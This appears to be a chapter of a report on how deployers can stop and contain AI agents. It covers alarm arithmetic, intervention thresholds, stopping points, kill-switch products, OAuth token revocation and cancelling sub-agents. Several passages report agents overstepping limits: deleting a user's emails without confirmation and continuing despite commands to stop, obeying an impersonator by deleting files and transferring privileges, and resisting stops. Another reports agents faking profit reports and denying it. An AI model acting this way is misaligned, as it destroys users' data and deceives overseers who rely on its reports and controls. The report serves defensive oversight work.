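### Seeing the harm without the power to stop it

US federal law assigns the emergency shutdown of a chemical plant to qualified operators. A worker who notices a hazard has only the right to refuse work that he reasonably believes could kill or seriously injure him. California gave oil refinery workers a larger role in shutdowns after a fire at Chevron's Richmond refinery in 2012. As Perez explains, refineries there must now let any employee recommend a shutdown and must give the qualified operator in charge of the unit the authority to order one.

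A right to recommend stopping the agent helps only if the recommendation arrives quickly. If the clerk needs 20 minutes to reach the accounts manager, and the manager needs another 10 to reach the security team, the agent makes 360 more payments in those 30 minutes.

A witness with full authority to stop something may still not do it. In February 2026 a man fell at the bottom of an escalator at a station near Boston, and his shirt tightened around his throat. Riders walked past for more than twenty minutes, although any of them could have pressed the marked stop button. A transit employee then stopped the escalator, but the man died ten days later. The transit authority ran a campaign reminding riders to use the buttons. When the same escalator trapped another person in July, someone stopped it within about two minutes. Two accidents are weak evidence, but they are consistent with the idea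 that people act faster when they know beforehand that the decision is theirs.

Professionals hesitate too. Airline pilots must abandon a landing when the approach is unstable, and they have the controls, training and authority to do so. Yet they do it in only about 3% of such approaches, according to Flight Safety Foundation figures that Perez cites.

The person who raises the alarm also needs an answer, because people who hear nothing may act on their own. At Holland Park station on the London Underground in 2013, smoke filled a carriage and passengers pulled the alarm. They saw no response and could not open the doors, so about thirteen climbed out onto the track. A clerk who reports a fraud and hears nothing may edit the supplier's record while the agent is still working from it.

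### Knight Capital

In 2012 the American broker Knight Capital lost more than 460 million dollars because it did not stop a faulty trading system in time. The system was ordinary software, not an AI agent, but it acted faster than its operators could understand. The account below follows *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order in which the US market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), settled its case against the firm. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

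In late July, Knight installed new code on the servers that sent its customers' share orders to the market. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and no one checked the work. That server still contained a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on.

When the market opened on 1 August, orders with that setting reached the eighth server and activated the old Power Peg function. Years earlier, Knight had moved the code that signalled to Power Peg that an order was complete, so the server kept sending orders without limit. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to some 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight's eventual loss averaged more than 10 million dollars per minute over that period.

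Knight had evidence of the fault before trading began. From 8:01, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the order router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. After the market opened at 9:30, senior employees saw a huge position building up in an account with a $2 million limit. Their monitoring tool did not display the limit, sent no automatic alerts and lagged when trading was heavy. It also could not block orders. Knight had an automatic shutdown for some of one trading group's strategies, but not for the router.

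Knight also had no procedure for halting the router and no instructions for handling a serious incident. Its technology staff therefore searched for the cause while the router kept trading. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. This made matters worse, because incoming orders then activated Power Peg on those servers too.

The repair would have made sense if the new code had caused the problem. Disconnecting the router would have worked whatever the cause, but it would have left customers' orders unfilled. The SEC concluded that the technology staff had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. Knight paid a penalty of 12 million dollars in what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the market access rule.

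### Why most alarms are false

More alerts might not have saved Knight. At a DuPont plant in La Porte, Texas, in 2014, operators saw high-pressure alarms and put them down to a familiar problem with condensed water. The cause was a toxic chemical, which escaped and killed four workers. When dangerous faults are rare, most alarms will be harmless, and people who see many harmless alarms have good reason to expect the next one to be harmless too.

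Suppose a company's agents complete 10,000 runs a day, where a run is one task from start to finish, and one of these runs is harmful. A detector catches 95% of harmful runs and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. On an average day it produces

- 1 × 0.95 = 0.95 true alarms, and
- 9,999 × 0.01 ≈ 100 false alarms.

There are about 105 false alarms for each true one, so a given alarm has slightly less than a 1% chance of being genuine. In general, if a share *p* of runs is harmful, the detector catches a share *s* of them and it wrongly flags a share *f* of the rest, the probability that an alarm is genuine is

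*ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

Even if the detector caught every harmful run, the probability that an alarm is genuine would rise only to 1%. The false-alarm rate matters far more. For half of all alarms to be genuine, the detector could wrongly flag only about one harmless run in 10,500.

The detection rate in this example is realistic. Perez cites an experimental monitor that caught 94.7% of agents' violations, on average 3.7 steps before they happened. The false-alarm rate may be too low, since even the lighter gate in *What Can Be Enforced?* held back 12% of tool calls, most of them presumably harmless.

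A person could review all 101 alarms, but at five minutes each this would take a full working day and turn up about one real problem. Perez, discussing research on human oversight, notes that people pay less attention when a task so rarely requires action.

A second check is more promising if its errors are unrelated to those of the first. If it is equally accurate and examines only the flagged runs, it leaves about one false alarm a day alongside 0.9 true ones, but the company misses nearly 10% of harmful runs instead of 5%. Two detectors that read the same log will tend to make the same mistakes, so the second check should use different information, such as the bank's records.

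The agent's account of what it did is a poor second check. Perez describes an experiment in which financial agents threatened with dismissal faked profit reports, overwrote the original data and denied it.

The clerk's knowledge of the supplier's complaint helps the company estimate the probability of an attack. Suppose one in twenty such complaints reveals a real attack. The complaint alone then raises the probability from 1 in 10,000 to 5%. If the detector also flags the same payments, the formula gives 83%, compared with less than 1% for the same alarm without the complaint. A company's security team cannot use this information if it never hears what suppliers tell the accounts department.

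### Choosing how far to intervene

How sure someone has to be depends on what the intervention would cost. For each degree of intervention, the deployer can estimate

*expected total cost = probability that the alarm is genuine × harm that would still occur + cost of the interruption*

and choose the degree with the lowest total.

Suppose an attacker directs every payment the invoice agent makes, the average payment is 300, and an investigation lasts an hour. Leaving the agent alone costs 720 × 300 = 216,000. Throttling it to two payments a minute, with an empty bucket at the start, reduces the loss to 36,000. Restriction, by blocking payments at the gateway, leaves a loss of perhaps 18,000, because the agent can still mislead clerks about bank details and the attacker may have copied the payment token. Suspension stops the agent from misleading clerks but leaves the token valid, so 9,000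 remains. Shutdown also cancels the token. Payments already in the bank's queue do not affect the choice, because they are the same in every case.

The interruption costs below are invented, as are the last two harm figures.

| Intervention | Harm remaining if the alarm is genuine | Cost of interruption | Total if 1% likely | Total if 20% likely | Total if 83% likely |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
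| None | 216,000 | 0 | 2,160 | 43,200 | 180,000 |
| Throttling | 36,000 | 300 | **660** | 7,500 | 30,300 |
| Restriction | 18,000 | 600 | 780 | 4,200 | 15,600 |
| Suspension | 9,000 | 1,500 | 1,590 | **3,300** | 9,000 |
| Shutdown | 0 | 6,000 | 6,000 | 6,000 | **6,000** |

On these figures, an alarm with no other evidence justifies restricting the agent, even though the alarm is almost certainly false. Restriction has the lowest expected loss when the probability of an attack is between about 2% and 10%, suspension between 10% and 50%, and shutdown above that. If all the possible harms were twice as large, these thresholds would fall by half, and a 25% chance of an attack would be enough for a shutdown. The thresholds would be higher in a hospital, where the interruption itself may hurt patients.

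The estimate of harm is likely to be the weakest input. According to IT Brew's *How to catch and kill a rogue agent*, the monitoring company WanAware found that nine in ten IT leaders thought they could root out rogue agents, but only 26% thought they could measure the agents' impact within minutes. A deployer can prepare rough estimates beforehand from payment limits and normal volumes. It should set a separate, fixed limit for harm that money cannot repair, because an average can hide a small chance of disaster.

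The table also treats each alarm as an isolated event. If the invoice agent alone set off 100 false alarms in its 500-minute day, one would arrive every five minutes, and throttling the agent for an hour after each would keep it throttled for the rest of the day. The company would then do better to hold only the flagged payment and wait for a second signal before slowing the rest.

Deliberating while the agent runs also costs money. At a 20% probability of attack, each minute the agent keeps paying costs an expected 12 × 300 × 0.2 = 720, while each minute of suspension costs about 25. It is therefore much cheaper to suspend the agent first and review the evidence afterwards, which is the reverse of what Knight did.

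Nobody will work this out correctly at 10:40 with a supplier on the phone. The company has to do the calculation in advance and turn it into a rule that names the evidence, the intervention and the people who may order it. For the invoice agent, the rule might be:

| Evidence | Intervention | Who may order it |
|---|---|---|
| One detector alarm | Throttling, or a hold on the flagged payment if alarms are frequent | The gateway, automatically |
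| One supplier's complaint about changed bank details | A hold on payments to that supplier | Any employee |
| Similar complaints from several suppliers | Suspension | The accounts manager or the security analyst on duty, without the other's consent |
| A complaint and a detector alarm about the same payments | Shutdown | The security analyst on duty |

Each person authorised to stop the agent needs a deputy, and the system has to verify that an order comes from one of them. They need not also be authorised to approve the agent's reactivation.

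A company that follows this rule will sometimes stop a healthy agent. Even when a complaint and an alarm coincide, about one shutdown in six will be unnecessary. If managers treat unnecessary shutdowns as blunders, employees will wait for certainty instead of following the written thresholds. London's railway byelaws take a more sensible approach, punishing passengers for setting off an emergency alarm only if they had no reasonable cause.

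## The points at which an agent can be stopped

A rule that lets the security analyst on duty shut down the invoice agent is of little use unless the analyst has a control that works. Perez identifies six points where someone can halt a running agent, and halting it at any one of them leaves something running elsewhere.

| Site | Who usually controls it | What a halt there achieves | What keeps running | Can the deployer reach it? |
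|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | The provider | The model produces no further output | Requests the harness already has | Only by asking the provider or blocking its own connection |
| Interfaces to tools | The deployer | The agent cannot use the blocked tools | The model, the harness, other tools | Yes |
| Server running the harness | The deployer or a cloud operator | That copy of the harness carries out no more steps | The model, and any copy of the harness elsewhere | Yes, unless the provider hosts the harness |
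| Servers running the model | The provider | The model stops answering requests | The harness and the tool calls it has already made | Only if the deployer hosts the model |
| Processors | The chip maker or a regulator | Computation on them would stop | Anything on other hardware | No |
| Power supply | The electricity company or the data centre | Machines on that supply stop | Everything on other machines | Only on its own premises |

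The order of the rows is not a shutdown sequence.

### From the model to the power supply

The provider can stop the model from producing output, for instance by suspending the company's account. The harness then gets no new requests from the model, but it still carries out the ones it has. If the model's last reply included requests for 30 payments, the harness makes all 30. The agent may also resume paying invoices within seconds if the company has set its harness to switch to a second provider's model whenever the first stops responding.

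The interfaces are the connections through which the harness uses email, the accounts database and the payment system. They are the most precise place to intervene, because the company can block payments there while the agent continues to read and match invoices. But Perez warns that the harness may retry the blocked call, substitute another tool or send the task by a different route. For example, the invoice agent could email a clerk to ask her to make the payment by hand. A customer's gateway also controls only the calls that pass through it, which excludes web searches that run on Anthropic's own servers.

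Shutting down the server that runs the harness stops all the steps the harness was carrying out there. The model remains available to its other users, and someone can start the harness again on another machine. Hosting software often does this automatically because it treats a missing server as a fault to repair. The company therefore has to change the setting that keeps the agent running before shutting down the server.

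The server may also share hardware with other servers, so switching off the whole machine would interrupt other work. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) covers the separation of agents from other workloads in interim advice from August 2026. Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* describes the NCSC's scale, which runs from an agent that shares a computer with other workloads, without isolation, to one on dedicated hardware. With dedicated hardware, a company can turn off the machine and stop only the agent.

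A provider can also stop the servers on which the model runs. Unlike suspending one account, this cuts off every customer those servers support. The company's harness keeps running, and the tool calls it has already made go ahead. A deployer can stop the servers itself only if it hosts the model. The strictest level of the NCSC's scale for network restrictions combines a locally hosted model with no external network access. A company at this level can switch off every machine its agent runs on, but it cannot use models that providers offer only online.

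Processors are more a possible future stopping point than a present one. Export controls determine who may acquire the chips that run the most capable models, but they do not let anyone stop a chip already in use. Researchers have proposed processors that work only while they hold a valid licence key, which the manufacturer or a regulator would renew periodically, as with a lease for an agent. Perez points out that such a control would be only as good as the renewal decision and the evidence behind it. An expired key would also halt everything else on the processor, so the control might suit a government facing a dangerous model but not a company with a faulty invoice agent.

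Cutting the power stops only the machines on that supply, and it may destroy or corrupt logs that investigators need. A company can unplug a computer in its own office, but not one in a cloud operator's data centre.

Perez adds a seventh site that the Hugging Face attack revealed, the channel through which agents communicate. OpenAI's agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages through a shared store of software components that they were meant to read but not modify. Closing that channel would have been another way to disrupt their joint work. The nearest equivalent in the invoice agent is the list where the matching sub-agent places invoices for the payment sub-agent. If the company blocks new entries, the payment sub-agent runs out of work after finishing the invoices already on the list.

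A company that buys access to a model can usually act on its own at only two of the original six sites, the tool interfaces and the harness's server. It can also block its own connection to the model. For anything else it depends on other firms, whose cooperation may be voluntary. Antivirus companies, internet domain registries and service providers worked together to contain Conficker, a computer worm that began spreading in 2008. A participant later recalled that the coalition could not force its members to do anything, because they would have quit. Perez therefore wants a plan, agreed before deployment, that binds every party whose help is needed to stop an agent. The invoice company could start by requiring the provider and the bank, in their contracts, to name an emergency contact and a maximum response time.

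### Why a typed stop is unreliable

Often the easiest way for a user to stop an agent is to type "stop" in the conversation. In February 2026 this did not work for Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta, who works on keeping AI systems under control. She was using OpenClaw, an agent running on a Mac mini, to sort her overflowing inbox and suggest which emails to delete or archive. She had told it to confirm before acting, but it began deleting emails without asking.

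Yue wrote in a post, which appears in ForkLog's *OpenClaw AI Agent Runs Amok, Deletes Meta Researcher’s Emails*, that she could not stop the agent from her phone and had to run to the computer "like I was defusing a bomb". Accounts of the damage differ. Goldman (2026) wrote in Fortune that the agent deleted the entire inbox, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* describes an attempt to delete emails that continued despite repeated commands to stop.

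Yue called it a "rookie mistake". The agent had worked for weeks in a test inbox, but her real inbox was much larger and triggered context compaction. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so the harness compresses the earlier part of a session as it nears that limit. Yue said that the agent lost her instruction to ask first during compaction. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that she had also removed every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find, and that she was not sure whether she had missed one.

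Compaction explains why the agent started deleting emails without permission, but not why Yue's commands to stop had no effect, since she sent them after the deletions had begun. Whatever the cause in her case, a typed command to stop can fail for several reasons. The model receives a message only when the harness next sends it text, so a harness working through 30 payments may finish them all before the model receives the command. The model may then misread the message, or give it less weight than the original task. Even if the main agent complies, its sub-agents may never receive the message.

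Some models have also acted against a stop, both in tests and in incidents. A deployer therefore needs a control outside the agent that works whatever the model outputs and that the agent cannot change. Yue had such a control, but it was at the computer and she was on her phone. The invoice company should make sure the people likely to notice a problem can use the control wherever they work.

Typing "stop" is still worthwhile if it causes no delay, because many agents will comply. The NCSC advises organisations to repeat critical instructions during long tasks, in case compression removes them, but not to rely on prompting alone.

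It can be hard to establish whether a control is outside the agent. The NCSC warns that agents may find and exploit weaknesses in the controls around them, so it recommends several layers of isolation and regular checks of their settings. A control at the bank is harder for the invoice agent to interfere with than a setting on the harness's own server, because the agent has no access to the bank's internal systems. However, the bank can stop only payments, so the agent could keep sending misleading emails.

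### Checking who gives the order

An agent that obeys a typed stop command can also be dangerous if it obeys the wrong person. Perez cites a case from *Agents of Chaos*, a 2026 study by Natalie Shapira and colleagues, in which a stranger changed his display name to match that of an agent's owner. The agent inferred that he was the owner, mainly from the name and the tone of the conversation, and made no further check. On his instructions it shut itself down, deleted its files and transferred its administrative privileges. Other agents, on a public messaging platform, carried out consequential tasks for strangers as readily as for their owners.

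The shutdown may have done less damage than deleting the files, which destroyed possible evidence, or transferring the privileges, which took control away from the owner. At the invoice company, a fraudster could do harm just by halting the matching sub-agent and nothing else, since this could remove the check on duplicate invoices while payments continued.

A system that receives a stop command therefore has to verify who sent it. Perez adds that the system must also verify whether that person may order the particular intervention. A clerk at the invoice company may hold payments to one supplier, for example, but only the security analyst on duty may shut the agent down. Both checks and the mechanism that carries out the stop should run outside the agent. Otherwise the agent could decide whether a valid order applies to it. The agent also has to be prevented from changing the list of authorised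 people, since the agent in Shapira's study was able to give its own privileges away.

If authentication requires three passwords, the control will be slow to use in an emergency, and an analyst who has forgotten one will not be able to use it. The company can reduce this problem by requiring less proof to stop the agent than to restart it. On the figures assumed for the invoice agent, a hoax that suspends it for an hour costs 1,500. A hoax that restarts it while an attacker is directing its payments could cost 216,000 in the same time. A single secure login may be enough for a suspension, while a restart could require a second person's approval.

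The login should also work when the company's main systems are down. Otherwise, an agent that disrupts those systems could block the analyst's access to the stop control.

### What commercial kill switches reach

Several companies now sell such controls. The products act at different points, and a buyer cannot tell which point from the phrase "kill switch".

CrowdStrike, a US cybersecurity company, launched its AI Kill Switch on 3 November 2026 as part of Falcon Guardian, its platform for monitoring agents. The company's announcement describes ending an agent on the machine where it runs. However, EconoTimes' *CrowdStrike Launches AI Kill Switch as Wider Agent Controls Remain in Development* (2026) reports that the version available at launch only blocks the agent's access to its models, through CrowdStrike's own gateway or another company's. CrowdStrike gave no date for adding termination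 on the machine and was still developing wider containment controls for cloud environments, identities, online business applications and browsers.

CrowdStrike (2026) summarises the product as quick control over model access and a foundation for coordinated containment. At the invoice company, the version available at launch would, without the provider's help, stop the model from requesting new payments. But blocking the model does not stop the harness, which could still finish a batch of payments it had already received. The planned termination on the machines should close much of this gap for agents on computers with CrowdStrike's software.

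Another limit is that a block at the gateway may not stop an agent that runs a local model, since the model need not use the gateway. In a second announcement, CrowdStrike (2026) made a similar point as part of its sales argument, saying that tools which only watch the network "go blind" when an agent runs a local model whose traffic never crosses it. A company that hosts its own model gains control of the model's servers but may lose the ability to stop the agent at the gateway.

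Falcon Guardian also includes hooks, which are checks that enforce rules inside widely used agents such as Claude Code, OpenAI Codex and GitHub Copilot. CrowdStrike acknowledges that hooks can inspect the prompt but not the model's response, and that they cannot catch every action. It therefore favours combining controls on the agent, the network and the machine. The argument is sound, though CrowdStrike sells all three kinds of control.

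JetStream's product revokes a single agent's access rights, which suits an agent that mostly calls protected services. Revoking the invoice agent's rights could stop it from opening the payment system even if the harness kept running and the model kept producing requests. But revoking rights does not by itself end a program on the harness's server, and it has no effect on a service that never checks the agent's rights.

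TechRadar lists Microsoft's Entra Agent ID among the products that can block an agent. Microsoft has also announced Agent 365, which The Indian Express' *Crowdstrike gives enterprises an ‘off switch’ for misbehaving AI agents* describes as one of several new tools designed to track what agents do, what they can access and whether they remain trustworthy. An identity control can generally block an agent only at services that recognise its identity. If the invoice agent logs in to an old accounts program as "finance-admin", a login it shares with six employees, blocking the agent's own identity won't keep it out of that program.

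Separate identities also help people find the right agent. Ariel Parnes of Mitiga told Cybernews that the hard part is knowing in time which agent to stop, and proving afterwards what it did. If all three of the invoice company's sub-agents use the same account, the bank's records cannot show which one made a payment. The NCSC recommends giving each agent its own identity, distinct from those of people and other systems.

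These descriptions come mostly from the companies that sell the products and do not include measured stopping times or failure rates, so they are not evidence of how well the products work in a real incident. A buyer should try the switch in a stand-down drill and check the bank's and database's records for any action the agent took after the stop.

### Process, network and model link

Before CrowdStrike's launch, the NCSC had already advised more than the gateway block. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that organisations should be able to halt autonomous activity immediately, including, where necessary, by restricting network access and communication with the model's infrastructure. Turner quotes the agency's phrase for this, being able to "pull the plug", which may take more than ending the agent's own process.

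The invoice company example shows why, because each measure would miss something there. Suppose the main harness runs on one server and the payment sub-agent on another. The agent has also launched a small program on the first server that sends reminders to suppliers and does not need a model.

| What is still active | End the main harness's process | Cut the first server's network access | Block the link to the model |
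|---|---|---|---|
| Main harness | Stops it | It runs but cannot reach outside tools | It runs but receives no new requests |
| Payment sub-agent on the second server | May miss it | Misses it | Stops new requests, if the block covers both servers |
| Reminder program on the first server | May miss it | It runs but cannot send anything | Has no effect |
| Payments in the bank's queue | Has no effect | Has no effect | Has no effect |

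The three measures together stop the main harness, the reminder program and any new requests from the payment sub-agent. The sub-agent can still finish payments it has already received unless the company also cuts the second server's network access or blocks the payment interface. To stop payments in the bank's queue, the company must call the bank.

The gateway block that CrowdStrike offered at launch corresponds to the last column. Products that revoke access rights can block both servers from the payment system, but the reminder program may keep sending email if it uses a different account. The company may therefore need two products, or one product and a short script that its own staff maintain.

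Cutting off an agent's network access is easier if the company has already restricted it. The NCSC recommends denying connections by default and allowing only those the agent requires. If the invoice agent can contact only the accounts database, the email service, the payment system and the model, staff can cut it off by removing four entries from the list of allowed connections. If it can contact the whole internet, they have to isolate the server, which may also interrupt other programs on it.

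For an ordinary fault, staff should let the current payment finish before they disconnect the server. If an attacker may be directing the agent, they should disconnect the server at once.

Someone outside the organisation running an agent may notice a problem first. The NCSC encourages organisations to make their agents' activity easy to attribute, for example by using traceable internet addresses and adding identifying information to outgoing messages. In the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI did not trace the activity to its own agents until four days after Hugging Face had stopped it. Until then, Hugging Face could not have asked the operator to stop the agents everywhere else.

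## How a stop reaches credentials, sub-agents and scheduled jobs

Suppose the security analyst disconnects the invoice agent's server at 11:00. The payment sub-agent on the second server still has its own token, the evening job that retries failed payments still has a saved login, and the payment system may still be relying on a check it made at 8:00. The company therefore has to halt the software and withdraw access everywhere.

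### How an agent gets and passes on access

Many online services use OAuth, a standard in which an authorization server issues tokens to programs. An access token lets a program use a service for a limited time, often an hour or less. A refresh token lasts longer and lets the program get a new access token when the old one expires. The invoice agent's harness might hold a 60-minute access token for the payment system and a refresh token that works for months.

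When the agent starts a sub-agent, the harness can give it the same token. The payment system then can't tell the two apart, and nobody can cut off one without the other. *AIP* (2026), a proposed identity protocol for agents, gives each sub-agent its own key and a token that has narrower rights and typically expires within minutes. In the invoice company, the reading sub-agent would get a token for the mailbox but none for the bank. A sub-agent cannot widen its token's rights or extend its expiry, and by default the protocol allows only three steps of delegation. *AgentKernel* (2026) similarly prevents a sub-agent's credential from outlasting its parent's.

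A cruder arrangement is a permanent key that several agents share. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies warn that attackers can steal such keys, and recommend credentials that expire when the job is complete. They also want every delegation to have an expiry time and a record of each grant in the chain. The company will need that record to find everything the agent started.

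### Four ways to end access

| Method | How it works | What delays the stop |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry | The token stops working at a set time | The rest of the token's life |
| Revocation | The company asks the authorization server to cancel the token | The time until every service learns of it |
| Checking at each use | The payment system asks the authorization server whether the token is still active | Any stored answer that the payment system reuses |
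| Pushed signal | The identity system notifies services that access has ended | Delivery, and whether the service acts on the message |

Expiry needs no communication, so it works even when a service is cut off from the rest of the network. *AIP* prefers tokens that last less than an hour over a system for revoking them. But expiry achieves little if the agent still has a refresh token, because the harness will use it to get another access token.

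*OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) defines the standard request for cancelling a token. It requires authorization servers to be able to revoke refresh tokens, but only recommends that they be able to revoke access tokens. If a server can't revoke access tokens, cancelling the invoice agent's refresh token leaves its current access token working until it expires.

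Whether revoking an access token stops the agent also depends on the token's design. Some tokens are reference numbers that the payment system has to look up at the authorization server, and the lookup fails once the token has been revoked. Self-contained tokens carry a signed statement of the agent's rights, which the payment system can verify without contacting the server, and the signature stays valid after the company has withdrawn those rights. *A Stolen Token Is Useless. A Stale One Still Works* (Lane, 2026) discusses an essay on this problem by Michał Piszczek, who describes a token in this state as "cryptographically valid and operationally unauthorized".

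Under the standard, the server returns the same success code for a token it has revoked and for one that was never valid. An analyst who pastes in the wrong token therefore gets the same reply as for a successful revocation, so the confirmation is weak evidence that the intended token was revoked.

*OAuth 2.0 Token Introspection* (Richer, 2015) sets out the standard way to check a token at each use. The payment system sends the token to the authorization server, which returns whether it is active. The payment system may store the answer to save time, but the stored answer can be out of date. If it reuses answers for ten minutes, the invoice agent can make up to 120 payments with a revoked token.

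Pushed signals avoid the constant checking. The OpenID Shared Signals Framework is a standard for sending security events between organisations, and the Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP) defines events for it, such as the end of a session. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) applies the framework to agents. When the company's identity system reports a revocation, the authenticator destroys the agent's keys. If a message is lost, the agent keeps its access, so a company that uses signals still needs short-lived tokens as a backup.

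All of these methods are easier to use if the analyst knows which tokens the agent has. *Global Token Revocation* (Parecki, 2026) proposes a single request that cancels all of a user's tokens and makes the user log in again. This would help in an emergency, but if the invoice agent runs under a clerk's account, the clerk would also lose access. The proposal was still a draft in February 2026.

Some systems also tie a token to a secret key, so that a thief who copies the token can't use it without the key. Lane points out that this doesn't help when the attacker controls the program that holds the key. An attacker gains that control when an agent follows their planted instructions, because the agent's own harness will make the fraudulent request with the proper key.

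### How many payments can still go out

The cost of a slow stop depends on how fast the agent works. In the worst case, the number of actions it can take between the start of the problem and the end of its access is

*exposure = action rate × (detection time + decision time + propagation time + remaining token life)*.

Suppose an attacker starts directing the invoice agent's payments. Staff notice after 4 minutes and take 6 minutes to decide on a shutdown, and the revocation takes 1 minute to reach the authorization server, which then refuses to issue new tokens. The payment system does not check for revocations, so the agent's last access token works until it expires. If the agent obtained a 60-minute token just before the revocation arrived, it can make

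12 × (4 + 6 + 1 + 60) = 852 payments.

With a 5-minute token, the maximum is 12 × (4 + 6 + 1 + 5) = 192 payments. At an average of 300 per payment, the shorter token reduces the maximum loss from 255,600 to 57,600. On average, the revocation would arrive halfway through the token's life, which gives 492 payments for the longer token and 162 for the shorter one.

Lane reports a similar formula from Piszczek, who multiplies the rate of actions by the time needed to complete the revocation and by the average irreversible harm per action. But the formula counts time only from the decision, so it leaves out the first ten minutes of this example. With the 5-minute token, 120 of the 192 payments happen in those ten minutes. Shortening the token to one minute would prevent only 48 payments, while reaching the decision in one minute instead of six would prevent 60. Very short tokens also make a healthy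 agent more vulnerable to brief outages, because it stops working whenever the authorization server is unavailable for longer than a token lasts.

A company can limit a token by number of uses as well as by time. *The Bureaucracy of Speed* (Parakhin, 2026) simulates an agent that makes 100 calls per time step. After a revocation, a token that lasted 60 steps allowed 6,000 unauthorised calls. Cancelling the token immediately, with a network delay of 5 steps, allowed 500, and a token limited to 50 calls allowed 50. The results were the same in every run and follow from the chosen settings, so they illustrate the arithmetic rather than show how real systems behave. Still, a faster agent reaches a limit on uses sooner but can't exceed it.

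For the invoice agent, with the same 11 minutes of delay before the revocation takes effect, the options compare as follows.

| Limit on the token | Access left after the revocation | Most payments possible |
|---|---:|---:|
| Expires after 60 minutes | 60 minutes | 852 |
| Expires after 5 minutes | 5 minutes | 192 |
| Works for only 20 payments | 20 payments | 152 |
| Payment system checks it before every payment | None | 132 |

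The allowance of 20 applies to each token separately. If five payment sub-agents each have their own token, they can make 100 payments between them after the revocation.

### Finding everything that depends on the agent

To know which tokens to revoke, the company needs a record of what the agent has started, and it has to update that record every time an agent starts something new.

The map needs two kinds of arrow. An authorisation arrow runs from the invoice agent to the payment sub-agent, because the invoice agent started it and gave it its rights. A reliance arrow runs from the payment sub-agent to the matching sub-agent, because payments are only safe while the matching sub-agent is checking for duplicates. Authorisation arrows show what should lose access when the invoice agent stops, and reliance arrows show the order in which to stop things and who else will be affected.

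With this map, the company can stop the agent and its dependents in five steps:

1. Block new work. The authorization server, the scheduler and the queues all refuse new requests from the invoice agent. Otherwise it could start another sub-agent while staff are still working through the list.
2. Revoke from the top. Cancel the main agent's refresh token and access token before those of its sub-agents, because a parent with working access can replace a sub-agent as soon as someone stops it.
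3. Follow the authorisation arrows to every sub-agent, token, queue entry and scheduled job, including those that the sub-agents started. Tick each one off, so that a loop in the map doesn't trap the search.
4. If nobody else has authorised an item, end its access and cancel its jobs. If somebody has, leave it running but remove the work that came from the invoice agent.
5. Confirm with each service where the agent could act that it now refuses requests made on the agent's authority.

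If staff let the current payment finish, as they can after an ordinary fault, they should do so between the first two steps.

The last step is still necessary when the screen shows that everything has stopped. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, give an example in which the operator receives confirmation of the cancellation, revokes the token and sees the process exit. All three observations are accurate, but a queue elsewhere has already accepted a message, and a remote worker acts on it. They propose a fence at each receiving service, a rule that refuses anything that arrives later on the old authority.

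In their tests, two runs only sent a cancellation and a third only blocked new authorisations at the top. In all three, the service still carried out an action that the agent had scheduled earlier. When the service also had a fence, it refused the action. The test suite was small and involved no real providers, so it supports the logic of the procedure but doesn't show that companies could get every supplier to install fences. Khan built something similar for the six frameworks in the earlier tests, a gate outside the framework that every action has to pass through. It blocked all of the late actions, provided that no action could bypass it.

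The check can also miss a message in transit between two services. The matching sub-agent's server may report an empty outgoing queue just before it sends an invoice, and the payment sub-agent's server may report an empty incoming queue just before the invoice arrives. Both reports are accurate, but the payment still goes out. The company therefore has to compare what one side sent with what the other received.

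Zhu and Wang allow three results: stopped, not stopped and indeterminate. A service counts as indeterminate if it times out or offers no way to query it, block it or get a final receipt. If the bank doesn't answer, the analyst should tell the accounts manager that nobody knows yet whether payments have stopped.

### Where the search fails

The most obvious gap is an agent that isn't on the map. If an employee sets up a second copy of the invoice agent on a laptop to clear a backlog, the search will miss it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend comparing the register of agents with the agents actually running, and refusing access to any agent or key that is not on the register. Refusing access is the stronger measure because it also blocks copies that nobody has found, unless the employee copied the registered agent's key.

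During the search, the company may also find a credential that it cannot cancel for the agent alone because other programs share it, such as a bank login that payroll also uses. The company has to give each program its own login beforehand and then retire the shared one.

An agent can also keep its access after revocation by using stored permissions, which is harder to notice. The agencies describe a customer-support agent with a compromised scheduling component. The agent relied on permissions it had obtained earlier, so it could still reach sensitive account functions that should have required a fresh check for each request. The invoice agent would have the same weakness if the payment system checked its token at 8:00 and then kept the connection open all day. Staff would have to close the connection as well as cancel the token.

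Automatic restarts can undo a successful stop. The evening job may start the payment sub-agent again with its own saved login. Two background programs may also restart each other, in which case stopping them one at a time achieves nothing. The company has to disable both restart rules before ending the programs, then check again after the next scheduled start.

A credential that needs regular renewal can cut off some of what the search misses. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) describes an existing design in which a sub-agent's credential works only while it receives regular proof that its parent is still running. If the company shuts down the main harness, forgotten sub-agents soon lose their access. But if the company blocks only the model, the harness may keep sending the proofs.

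### What a cancellation message guarantees

Two widely used protocols, the Model Context Protocol (MCP) and the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), include a way to cancel a task. MCP connects agents to tools, and A2A lets agents pass tasks to one another, including across companies.

According to Zhu and Wang, neither MCP nor A2A guarantees that cancelled work stops. MCP treats cancellation as a change in the task's status, which may take time to reach everything involved. A2A specifies only an attempt to cancel. An acknowledgement therefore means only that the other side has received the request or tried to act on it. Sub-tasks may still be running, and a prepared payment may still go through.

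The protocols could hardly promise more, because the recipient may already have done something irreversible when a cancellation arrives. How quickly a tool reacts also depends on its design. Khan tested two versions of the same task on Temporal, a platform for running long jobs reliably. The version that regularly reported its progress received the cancellation and stopped, but the one that did not report carried out its action after the caller had seen the cancellation take effect. A deployer can ask a tool's supplier whether the tool checks for cancellation while it works, and should revoke the tool's credential in any case.

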